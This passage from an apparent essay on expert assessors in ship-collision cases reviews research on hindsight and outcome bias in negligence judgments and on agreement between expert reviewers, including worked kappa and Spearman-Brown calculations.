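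If professionals do share this knowledge, they should give similar answers without consulting each other. The Eleftheria judgment is no test of this, because its two assessors gave one joint answer. The meningitis evidence suggests that professionals may agree on the direction of good practice but differ on the amount. *A Proactive, Data-based Determination of the Standard of Medical Care in Pediatrics*, by the paediatrician John Lantos and a colleague, describes a case in which a three-week-old baby received antibiotics two hours after arriving at the doctor's office. The family's experts said the limit was 30 minutes, and the doctor's experts said two hours was acceptable. Both sides had an interest in those answers. The specialists in Meadow and Sunstein's survey had none, but their two groups still differed by 34 minutes. An appeal to shared knowledge is therefore more convincing when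 assessors say a ship should have slowed down than when they name a specific speed, such as 10 knots.

### Whether an answer outlasts its case

The remaining reply to the fairness objection is that published judgments teach the profession what to do next time. This cannot help the officer whose accident led to the judgment, but it could help later officers, provided the answers in those judgments reach them.

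In law, an assessor's figure applies only to the case in which it is given, whereas a ruling on what a collision rule means can bind later courts. Hart accepted that courts have a "rule-producing function" where existing rules do not settle the question. Advice that a ship should have slowed to about 10 knots concerns that ship in that traffic and visibility, and the next judge will ask new assessors about a different ship. The Court of Appeal distinguished the rule's meaning from the assessor's figure in the Kiveli case, when it ruled on the words "nearly ahead" without adopting Dorey's 5 degrees.

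Some figures influence later cases. Bryan drew his half-mile minimum from earlier cases, so findings about particular ships had become a rough benchmark for a judge. That helps lawyers who know the cases, but an officer would need someone to put the benchmark into training or standing orders.

The Honourable Company of Master Mariners, a professional body, has shown that this kind of translation is possible. Ten weeks after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in The Ever Smart, it published a 1,524-word summary for mariners. The four judgments in the case total 67,291 words. The summary explains when the crossing rule applies near a narrow channel, which is the sort of legal ruling later courts will follow. It does not prescribe a speed, distance or size of turn.

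Hill Dickinson agrees that judgments contain useful guidance and suggests that maritime training should cover them. It also points out difficulties, such as deciding which countries' courts to include and what to do when their judgments conflict. A collection of assessors' answers would also need to record the ship, traffic, visibility and range for each figure. Without them, "at least 30 degrees" could easily become a fixed rule that the assessors never proposed.

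Lantos and his colleague describe the same loss in medicine, where experts create the standard of care anew for each trial and it disappears when the trial ends. They propose using hospital records to chart how long treatment takes across many patients, and leaving juries to decide where on the chart substandard care begins. Ships' electronic tracks might similarly show how fast ships travel in fog. An assessor could then tell the judge whether most ships in that lane slow to 10 knots. If most do not, the judge would still need advice on whether they should.

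## What knowing the outcome does to expert judgment

Commodore Dorey and the two assessors in the Eleftheria case already knew that the ships had collided when they said what a competent officer would have done. We can't tell from their answers whether this made them stricter, because nobody asked other mariners to judge the same approach without knowing about the collision. Psychologists have made that comparison for other kinds of conduct by giving people the same account of a decision with different endings or none, then comparing their judgments.

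### Two effects of knowing the ending

Baruch Fischhoff produced the first experimental evidence of hindsight bias in 1975. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico 2003) describes the experiment, in which five groups read about a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The conflict could have ended in four ways. One group was told nothing about the ending. Each of the other four was told that a different ending had occurred, then asked how likely it would have thought each ending without knowing the outcome. Each of these groups tended to rate its own ending as more likely than the other groups did, even though at least three of the four endings had never happened.

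Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters 1999) describes their best-known experiment, in which participants judged a surgeon's decision to perform a heart bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Those who read that the operation had succeeded judged the decision more favorably than those who read that it had failed. Both groups were given the same figure for the risk, so a mistaken estimate of it can't explain the difference.

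The two biases need different remedies. Reliable figures on how often ships collide in fog might correct an assessor's belief that this collision was bound to happen, but they would not stop the assessor from thinking worse of the officer because people drowned.

In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen recently repeated such tests in ten experiments whose methods they registered in advance. In one, 169 Americans read about a strawberry farmer who refurbished her workers' kitchens instead of paying for flood protection. Some read that the river stayed low, and others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. The negligence ratings differed by 0.61 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a moderate effect. The difference in how much punishment participants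 thought she deserved was almost twice as large.

The researchers then asked 84 other people to judge a lucky farmer and an unlucky one side by side. About four in five rated the two as equally negligent. Most people do not seem to think the outcome should affect a judgment of negligence, but it affects theirs when they see only one case.

### A flood risk that most people would have taken

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight in a mock negligence trial. They used a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The city of Duluth had to decide whether to pay a bridge operator $100,000 a year to stay on through the winter, when no boats were running. The operator could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so the precaution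 was worth taking only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to half-hour recordings with slides. Twenty-five heard a planning hearing held before any flood. Another 26 heard a trial held after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The same six witnesses gave almost identical evidence in both versions. A meteorologist, for example, said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

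At the hearing, 6 of the 25 participants (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of the 26 mock jurors (58%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator, the same choice most people at the hearing would have made.

Another 25 students heard the trial with added warnings. At the start, the judge told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine there had been no flood and think of the wasted wages. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways things could have gone. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) still held the city liable, so the warnings made almost no difference.

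The setting may explain part of the gap between the hearing and the trial, since a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. The participants were also students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion. Kamin and Rachlinski add that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the hindsight judgment could be more accurate. But this would not make the verdict fair to the city, which had to decide before the flood.

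### Doctors judging other doctors

*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether professional knowledge protects experts from these effects, using 112 practising anaesthetists and 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own view of reasonable and prudent practice, much as a judge asks an assessor to do.

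Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. All the reviewers knew something had gone wrong, so the severity of the injury was enough to change their opinion of the care.

Later experiments compared ratings of the same care after harm and after recovery. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, summarises a 2019 study in which Banham-Hall and Stevens asked 93 doctors to score the care in three short cases. The doctors scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as poor when the patient died the next day and as good when the patient recovered. The outcome had a similar but smaller effect on scores in a headache case and none in a chest pain case. Senior doctors were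 as susceptible to the bias as junior ones.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, added a useful comparison by not telling some doctors the outcome. The 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, judged four cases chosen to range from excellent to poor care. The table shows the percentage who called the care adequate in the three cases where the outcome affected their judgments.

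| Case, with the quality of care set in advance | Patient did badly | No outcome given | Patient did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised that the bad outcome was rare, whether or not it had occurred. An earlier American study of the same cases found a similar pattern. But the type of complaint does not predict where the bias will appear, since Banham-Hall and Stevens found it in their headache case but not in their chest pain case.

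van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees to mark the diagnostic reasoning in six cases. In every case, the trainee had failed to consider a plausible second diagnosis. In one version the patient recovered anyway, and in the other the missed diagnosis harmed the patient. The average mark out of 10 was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the same mistake passed when the trainee was lucky and failed when the trainee was not.

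### Where experts resisted, or seemed to

The results are less clear for two groups closer to the courtroom. For *Hindsight Bias Among Psychiatrists* (2007), LeBourgeois, Pinals and colleagues recruited 235 American psychiatrists. About half belonged to a professional body for forensic psychiatry, the branch that deals with legal cases. The psychiatrists read about a suicidal man whom a doctor sent home from an emergency room and a potentially violent man whom a doctor discharged from hospital. Half learned beforehand that the first man shot himself two days later and that the second killed someone after five days.

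The psychiatrists who knew the outcomes rated the risk at the time of release higher on a seven-point scale, but they were not significantly more likely to say the care fell below the professional standard. This is encouraging for the use of experts in court, since the judgment about the care matters more to the defendant than the risk rating.

A yes-or-no question about the standard of care may miss small shifts that a seven-point scale picks up, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Caplan and colleagues found large shifts using only three categories. The psychiatrists may also have thought that a competent doctor can reasonably release a patient who poses some risk, in which case a slightly higher risk estimate would not change their verdict.

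The forensic psychiatrists' risk ratings did not rise significantly when they knew the outcome. But forensic psychiatrists who were not told the outcome already gave higher risk ratings than their colleagues. They may have learned from legal cases to set outcomes aside. Or they may have learned to expect a bad outcome in any file they are sent, which would have left their ratings less room to rise.

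The other group consisted of 42 general practitioners who write independent expert reports. They judged whether a colleague had breached the duty of care in six scenarios, and half of them knew what had happened to the patient. Those who knew were less likely to support the colleague, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts also varied widely in how strictly they judged the same scenario, whether or not they knew the outcome.

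This result is weak evidence that experts in court are unaffected by knowing the outcome. With 21 experts in each group, only a large difference would stand out from chance. If 15 experts in one group and 9 in the other had supported the doctor in a single scenario, the gap of 29 percentage points would still not have been statistically significant on the usual test. Pooling the six scenarios helps, but not enough to rule out an effect that would matter to a defendant.

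### Judges, insolvency specialists and mariners

The decision-maker knows the outcome too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, in which 84 German judges read a criminal case with or without the harm that followed. Those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable, which led them to find negligence more often. Their training had not removed the bias, but they were 31 on average and had at most eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold for an experienced Admiralty judge.

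Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, note that other studies of judges gave mixed results. In one, judges deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for a search managed to ignore what the search had found. In another, judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors.

Strohmaier and colleagues tested European insolvency professionals, most of whom investigate or decide directors' liability as part of their work. The 633 included in the analysis read about a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. Half also read that the company went bankrupt. This half were asked to ignore the bankruptcy when estimating how likely it had been at the time, and they largely did, giving an average of 52% against 48% in the other group. But they rated the plan much worse, at an average of 6.2 against 4.8 on an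 11-point scale where higher numbers are worse. They also held the chief executive somewhat more responsible.

The psychiatrists showed the reverse pattern. Their risk estimates shifted, but their verdicts showed no clear shift. A court therefore can't assume that an expert whose risk estimate looks sensible has judged the conduct fairly, or that an expert who reached a fair verdict estimated the risk without bias.

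Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind with nautical assessors. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, lists the areas of law that the bias affects as medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patents and criminal cases, with no separate category for shipping.

Assessors might do better than the doctors in these studies. Most of the doctors read a page or two and answered a survey. Dorey had a far fuller record, and he knew that two teams of lawyers would examine his answers. Peters makes a similar argument about jury trials, where the stakes are higher, the facts are fuller and the jurors have to discuss the case. He thinks these features could weaken the bias considerably, though probably no single one would remove it.

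If knowing about a collision makes assessors stricter, it is also more likely to affect answers that depend on opinion than those that depend largely on measurement, such as whether a compass bearing stayed steady. How big a turn good seamanship required is a matter of opinion, as the choice of 30 degrees in the Eleftheria case shows.

### What an accident can properly prove

Not every effect of knowing the outcome is a mistake. Careless people cause more accidents than careful ones, so an accident is some evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 10% of officers in a certain situation are careless, and that harm follows 5% of careless acts and 1% of careful ones. Among 10,000 officers, the numbers would be:

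| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless officers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Careful officers | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| All officers | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 140 officers whose actions led to harm, 50 (about 36%) were careless. Someone who knows only that harm occurred should therefore raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to 36%. Even so, most of these officers were careful. A good outcome is much weaker evidence, since it lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.6%.

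Sanchirico applies this reasoning to what a defendant knew. An accident suggests that the danger was greater than we thought. If the defendant was well placed to know about the danger, as a manufacturer usually is with its own product, the accident also makes it more likely that the defendant knew.

He illustrates this with two urns, one containing 75 red balls and 25 black and the other the reverse. A coin toss decides which urn to use. One group privately sees a ball drawn from it and put back. A second group, which doesn't see this ball, should think there is a 50% chance that it was red. The experimenter then draws a red ball from the same urn in front of everyone. The chance that this is the mostly red urn is now 75%, so the chance that the first group saw a red ball rises to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The second group has used a later event to learn something about what the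 first group knew.

In the flood experiment, the city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so a mock juror could reasonably suspect that the city knew more about the danger than its witnesses revealed. Part of the rise from 24% to 58% may therefore have been sound reasoning. Likewise, the surgeon in Baron and Hershey's experiment might have known something about the patient that the participants did not.

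The side-by-side test with the two farmers does not fully answer this objection. Seeing both farmers together makes it obvious that they knew the same things, so the comparison removes the sound inference along with the bias. Nobody has established how much of the effect in these experiments is error. Sanchirico warns that a remedy designed to remove the whole effect could make verdicts less accurate.

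But his argument is weaker when there is a good record of the conduct. In the example of the 10,000 officers, harm is five times as likely after a careless act because careless officers look away from the radar, turn late or turn too little. Someone who can't see any of this has to infer it from the accident, but an assessor with a complete record can judge the behaviour directly. If two officers saw the same radar picture and made the same turn, and only one collided, because of what the other ship then did, both deserve the same verdict, since an assessor with that record learns nothing more about the officer from the collision.

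Most records fall between these extremes. Suppose a record shows most of what an officer did, and any carelessness it misses would raise the chance of harm only from 1% to 1.5%. If an assessor who has studied the record sees a 10% chance that the officer was careless, learning that harm occurred should raise that estimate to about 14%, not 36%. The Kiveli's recordings left gaps of this kind because they could not show what the chief officer saw or thought.

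An expert can also learn from an accident that a practice is more dangerous than the profession believed. That knowledge helps set future rules but, as in *Roe v Minister of Health*, it does not show that a careful person could have known about the danger beforehand.

### Why warnings fail and what works better

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it has a poor record. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier experiments in which researchers explained the effect to participants, urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers. None of these methods worked. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that the bias comes from careful thinking, not from haste. People look for the causes of what happened, give most weight to the facts that point towards it and neglect the rest, so asking them to think harder may just produce more of the same reasoning.

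Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem either. The supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' experiment wrote comments on each trainee and then marked the trainee again. About 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome, but the marks did not change significantly. An assessor could write an answer entirely about seamanship and still have been influenced by knowing about the collision.

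As a safeguard, Kneer and Skoczen had 175 people estimate the chance of a flood before learning whether it had happened. The gap between the two outcomes in ratings of a farmer's negligence was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 without the early estimate, but the researchers could not distinguish this reduction from chance. Participants still judged negligence after learning the outcome, and estimating the risk beforehand seems to be a poor substitute for making that judgment beforehand.

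Considering another ending helped more. In a further experiment with 321 people, some participants read both possible endings before learning which one had occurred. The gap in negligence ratings was 0.60 standard deviations for those who read only one ending and 0.12 for those who read both. For blame, the gaps were 0.94 and 0.48.

The judge's instruction that failed in the flood trial set a different task. It only invited jurors to imagine other outcomes, whereas Kneer and Skoczen wrote out the alternative for their participants. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the earlier successes came when people had to state reasons for an alternative outcome or list the facts that supported it. When Oeberst and Goeckenjan wrote, no one had tested the method on judges deciding criminal negligence.

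Some of the questions in the Kiveli case required Dorey to work through alternatives of this kind, such as whether the ships would have passed clear if the Kiveli had not turned to port. The judge asked these questions to find out what caused the collision. Answering them may also have reduced hindsight bias, but nobody has tested that.

The best remedy in Kneer and Skoczen's experiments was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened. This is harder in court, where the expert normally knows the outcome. The psychiatrists gave higher risk ratings when they knew about the deaths, so an expert's estimate could contain the same bias it was meant to correct. It would be safer to take the estimate from earlier records or from an expert who doesn't know the outcome. Even a sound estimate may not be enough, since Baron and Hershey's participants knew that the surgical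 risk was 8% and still judged the surgeon by the result.

### Hiding the outcome

Hiding the outcome prevents both biases, provided the expert really doesn't know it. The Dutch results suggest how much difference this might make. In the abdominal pain case, 84% of doctors who weren't told the outcome called the care adequate, compared with 44% of those who knew the patient had done badly.

Hiding the outcome from experts can also count against defendants, because a good outcome can make poor care look adequate. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, 24% of experts called it adequate when told the patient did well, but only 8% did when they weren't told the outcome.

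The main difficulty for experts in court is that merely being asked for an opinion reveals that something went wrong, a point Hugh and Tracy (2002) make about medical experts in *In reply*. They were answering Arnold (2002), whose *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports* had suggested that experts read all of a doctor's notes on a patient from the beginning before they look at the allegations or at what happened afterwards. Hugh and Tracy agreed that this would be ideal but suspected that experts rarely do it.

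Hiding only part of the outcome from an expert can still help. The anaesthetists all knew that the patient had been harmed, but learning how severe the harm was changed their ratings by about 30 percentage points. An expert who knows that there was an accident, but not whether anyone died, is protected from that effect. A body that reviews many cases could also include some that ended well, so that experts can't infer from receiving a file that something went wrong.

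Courts have more trouble hiding the outcome from the person who decides. American scholars have proposed splitting trials so that a jury decides on negligence before it hears about the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that a jury could remain unaware that an accident had happened. Many American courts already use a more modest split, in which jurors decide liability before they hear evidence about damages. Peters cites an experiment with mock juries in which defendants won more often under this arrangement, although the plaintiffs who won received larger awards.

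Oeberst and Goeckenjan think a split trial is impossible in Germany, partly because the court must decide whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm that actually occurred. They suggest giving expert witnesses only the information the defendant had at the time. This would not work in a case that had been widely reported.

The same idea would suit many of the questions judges ask nautical assessors. An assessor could see both ships' tracks and the available radar information up to 05:47, say what a competent officer would have done next, and then see the next few minutes. Dorey's third question already divided the approach into seven moments. The assessor would have to see the rest before answering questions about what caused the collision or whether a late turn would have prevented it.

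Dorey could not have given a blind first answer, because he had already sat through the trial. Such an answer would have to come before the trial, or from a mariner who had not attended it.

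## How often experts agree about the same conduct

If Commodore Dorey had been unavailable for the Kiveli trial, another Elder Brother would have answered the 17 questions, and nobody knows how many of the answers would have changed. Hiding the outcome would remove one source of disagreement, but two mariners who read the same papers and know nothing of the collision can still disagree about what a competent officer should have done. The verdict on the officer may then depend on which of them the court appointed.

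### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two experts give the same answer. It can mislead when most of the conduct is acceptable. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 cases and each finds fault with 10:

| | B finds fault | B finds no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds fault | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A finds no fault | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

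They agree on 90 cases, which sounds impressive. But two reviewers who each picked 10 cases at random would agree on about 82, because both would fault 1 case (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would fault 81 (0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is a statistic that subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. A kappa of 0.44 is not reassuring for the people under review, because reviewer B clears five of the ten people reviewer A criticises.

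Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each reviewer had faulted 50 of the 100 and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. So a kappa measured on routine cases may not apply to disputed ones.

When experts give scores on a scale, researchers usually report single-rater reliability instead. This is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the rater or noise. For yes-or-no judgments by raters who are about equally strict, the two statistics are close. Neither has an official pass mark. According to *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, researchers often call a reliability of 0.7 or more good, and professionals who review each other's work often fall short of it.

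### Why courts have almost no figures for assessors

To calculate kappa, a researcher needs at least two experts who have separately answered the same questions about many cases. A collision trial doesn't produce this data, because one assessor or one pair answers once, and the pair in the Eleftheria case answered jointly.

An appeal could supply a second opinion, since the Court of Appeal often sits with two new assessors, but judges discourage asking them the same questions. In *The Savina* (1976, Lloyd's Law Reports), a House of Lords case about two ships that collided near Ras Tanura, Lord Simon thought that repeating the trial judge's questions was "at least inviting embarrassment and complication" and should be exceptional, unless the appellant was challenging the original advice.

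The Court of Appeal quoted that warning in the Kiveli case, where some of the draft questions for the new assessors closely resembled questions Dorey had already answered. Both sides agreed that the court should not ask them, because they concerned the meaning of the collision rules. Lord Justice Coulson also suggested making assessors optional on appeal and requiring appellants to say which of the first assessor's opinions they challenge. These changes would save time and money, but they would also leave fewer second opinions to study, all from cases where someone already thought the first opinion was wrong.

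We therefore know of disagreements only where litigation happened to reveal them. In 1925 a steam barge and a steamer collided in a Liverpool dock after the gates suddenly opened. The trial judge sat with two Elder Brethren, according to Lloyd's Law Reports. The Court of Appeal sat with a rear-admiral and a merchant captain, who gave "diametrically opposite advice" (*The Llanelly*, Lloyd's Law Reports, 1925), and the court allowed the appeal. The House of Lords heard the case the following year with a third pair of assessors, according to Lloyd's Law Reports, bringing the number of mariners who had advised on the collision to six.

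In one Indian case, the judges recorded why two assessors disagreed. The Supreme Court of India's *The Asiatic Steam Navigation Co., Ltd vs Sub-Lt. Arabinda Chakravarti* (1959) concerned the Nizam, a cargo ship leaving Madras in December 1940, and the Kalawati, a naval patrol ship coming in. The appeal judges in Bombay found that at 6:48 p.m. the Nizam was still steering to port, towards the Kalawati's path. They asked their two assessors what the Kalawati should have done. Commander Kale was emphatic that it had to turn to port. Captain Malcolm said it should have turned to starboard, because its officers should have assumed that the Nizam would sooner or later correct its mistake.

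Kale and Malcolm had the same facts but disagreed about the direction of the turn, though they agreed that the Nizam should have reversed its engines earlier. The judges preferred Kale's advice, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision. The trial judge's nautical advisers had agreed with him that turning to starboard was right. But the trial judge had accepted a different account of when the Nizam turned, so their advice doesn't show how mariners would divide on the same facts.

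Such differences may come from the assessors' professional backgrounds. In the Supreme Court, Captain Cleeve, one of the court's own assessors, was asked about the Kalawati, which had entered the channel on the wrong side. He said that he would never do this as the captain of a merchant ship but might do it as the captain of a naval one. English practice on appeals makes some allowance for background, since the default pair of assessors is one Elder Brother and one member of the Honourable Company of Master Mariners.

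These cases show that qualified mariners can give opposite answers to basic questions, but not how often they do. Law reporters note a conflict between assessors because it is unusual or because it mattered, but they don't note when a second pair would have agreed with the first. Lloyd's Law Reports, for example, noted the conflict in *The Miraflores and the Abadesa* (1966) under the heading "Conflicting advice".

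### Doctors reading the same medical record

Researchers have much better data on doctors who review other doctors' care. In a typical study, several doctors read the same patient's record, without conferring, and judge whether the care was adequate or whether it harmed the patient. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites two reviews of such studies. Goldman (1992) found an average kappa of 0.31 across the early studies, and a later review by Lilford and colleagues found kappas from 0.32 to 0.70.

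*Identifying Adverse Events Caused by Medical Care* (Localio and colleagues, 1996) compared 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 doctors. The two doctors flatly disagreed about whether medical care had injured the patient in about 13% of the pairs, and both said that it had in only 10%. *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) asked 14 specialists to judge whether better care could have prevented the deaths of 111 patients in American veterans' hospitals. Even averaging two reviewers' ratings gave a reliability of only 0.34.

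A larger panel showed how much agreement depends on which two reviewers are chosen. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), 30 doctors rated 319 cases, and the overall kappa was 0.28. The median for all possible pairs of reviewers was 0.26, but individual pairs ranged from −0.07 to 0.62. A hospital that happened to choose the best-matched pair might conclude that its review process worked fairly well, even though the worst-matched pair agreed no more often than chance would predict.

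The same researchers found no significant link between the ratings doctors gave and their years of experience, previous work as a reviewer, involvement in lawsuits, country of practice or attitude to patient safety. They were testing whether some kinds of doctor gave higher ratings, not whether some were more consistent, so experience may still help in ways they didn't measure. But these results give no reason to think that a court could solve the problem of unreliable reviewers by appointing someone more senior.

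### Three evaluators for every defendant

The best evidence from courts comes from Hawaii, where the law requires three separate evaluations when a felony defendant's mental state is in question. The court appoints all three evaluators, who are psychiatrists or psychologists and may not discuss the case with each other. Since neither side hires them, loyalty to a client cannot explain their disagreements.

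The psychologists Neil Gowensmith, Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini collected the reports with colleagues and counted how often all three evaluators reached the same conclusion. They describe the results for three legal questions in *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, published in The Jury Expert in 2013. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the kappas are calculated from those percentages.

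| Question | All three agreed | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Can the defendant understand the trial and work with a lawyer? (first evaluation) | 71% | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Was the defendant legally sane at the time of the crime? | 55% | 0.35 |
| Can the patient safely leave the hospital under supervision? | 53% | 0.24 |

For the question about sanity, the researchers calculated that three evaluators would agree by chance in 31% of cases, so kappa is (0.55 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 0.35. The first row gives a range because the published figures don't show which opinion the majority held on divided panels. The last two rows have almost the same percentage but different kappas, because most evaluators thought most patients were ready to leave, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

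Other studies of sanity opinions found similar levels of agreement. Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, report a kappa of 0.39 from another study of Hawaii's three-person panels. They also cite a meta-analysis of real-case studies by Guarnera, Murrie and colleagues, which found a kappa of 0.41 for sanity and 0.49 for fitness to stand trial. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* reports that kappa in the individual sanity studies ranged from 0.28 to 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.53 for the average. Its authors consider such agreement unsatisfactory for criminal courts, which have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

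The three questions produce such different results because they require different kinds of judgment. Fitness to stand trial is fairly clearly defined in law and concerns the defendant's present abilities, which the evaluator can observe. To judge sanity, the evaluator must reconstruct the defendant's state of mind at the time of the alleged offense. Evaluators agreed on sanity less often when the defendant had been abusing drugs or alcohol, since they then had to separate the effects of the substance from those of the illness.

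The release question has a different weakness, which is that the statute gives no guidance beyond the test of whether a patient can "be safely managed in the community." The researchers asked 46 certified evaluators to rank 21 factors that might bear on the answer, and past violence was the only one that more than half considered important. The evaluators were also almost evenly divided about what the statute meant, so two of them could disagree about a patient because they interpreted it differently.

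In one attempt to improve agreement through clearer questions and better training, psychiatrists still disagreed about what the same evidence meant. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports two studies in which three psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interview with each disability claimant and used the same standard method to estimate how much that person could work. The studies were set up to compare limited with intensive training, but single-rater reliability was 0.43 in the first, with 30 patients, and 0.44 in the second, with 40. The samples were small enough to hide a modest benefit from the training.

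### What judges did with split opinions

Hawaii's judges could see when the experts disagreed, which a judge with only one assessor cannot do. *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?*, a study of 483 reports on 165 defendants, found that the judges followed the majority opinion on sanity in 91% of cases. When they rejected it, they usually found the defendant sane, according to The Jury Expert. A judge found the defendant insane against the majority view in only one of 91 cases.

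Judges deciding fitness to stand trial were far more likely to depart from the majority when the panel had split two to one, and they usually did so to find the defendant unfit. They overruled evaluators most often on release, where they tended to keep the patient in hospital. The judges seem to have treated disagreement as a reason for caution, but the cautious choice depended on which mistake they feared more. Deciding which mistake is worse is the judge's job, and a judge who hears only one confident assessor may not notice that the decision is needed.

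Patients also returned to hospital more often when the evaluators had disagreed about them. The courts released 43 of the 62 patients who applied to leave, and the researchers followed those released for up to three years. Of the 29 whom all three evaluators had considered ready, 10 (about 34%) went back to hospital, compared with 10 of the 14 (71%) on whom the evaluators had disagreed. These numbers are small, but if the difference is real, a court that saw only a majority opinion, or only one expert, would have missed a useful warning.

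Agreement does not prove accuracy either. Three evaluators had agreed that those 29 patients were ready for release, but 10 returned to hospital. A return doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong, since a patient's condition can change, but the evaluators' agreement did not reliably predict that a patient would stay out of hospital.

### What discussion changes

When experts disagree, a common response is to have them discuss the case, since one may have missed an entry in the record and another may have misunderstood the question. In *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality*, Hofer and colleagues (2000) tested whether discussion makes judgments more reliable. Thirteen doctors reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients with serious complications, such as kidney failure. They rated each case alone, then discussed it in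 pairs and rated it again.

Discussion made the doctors in each pair agree much more, raising the reliability of their quality-of-care ratings from 0.35 to 0.58. But each pair settled on its own view. Among doctors from different pairs who had reviewed the same records, reliability barely rose, from 0.14 to 0.17.

This matters a great deal for nautical assessors who sit in pairs. When two Elder Brethren confer and give the judge one answer, the judge can infer little from their agreement about what another pair would have said. In The Llanelly, the pair on appeal disagreed with the pair at the trial. Discussion may still help correct plain mistakes, such as the wrong course figure in Dorey's table, and it may produce better reasons. Hofer and colleagues measured consistency and could not tell whether the second ratings were more accurate.

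Discussion also hides how far assessors initially agreed unless someone records their first answers. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting this kind of research, gives the example of a project that sent discrepancies between nurses' and doctors' ratings to an expert reviewer. This produces one answer per case, but a reader would need the ratings from before the expert stepped in to find out how far the nurses and doctors had agreed.

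### How many experts are enough?

Taking an average is a more dependable way to use several experts, provided they work independently. One may be unusually strict and another may misread a time, but such errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

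With a single-rater reliability of 0.25, three raters reach 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.50, and twelve reach 3 / 3.75, or 0.80.

| Raters | If one rater's reliability is 0.25 | If one rater's reliability is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

To see why the formula works, suppose real differences between cases contribute 1 unit of variance to the scores, and each rater's own errors contribute 3. One rater's reliability is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. Averaging three independent raters divides the error variance by three, to 1 unit, which raises reliability to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. With twelve raters, the error variance falls to 0.25 and reliability rises to 0.8.

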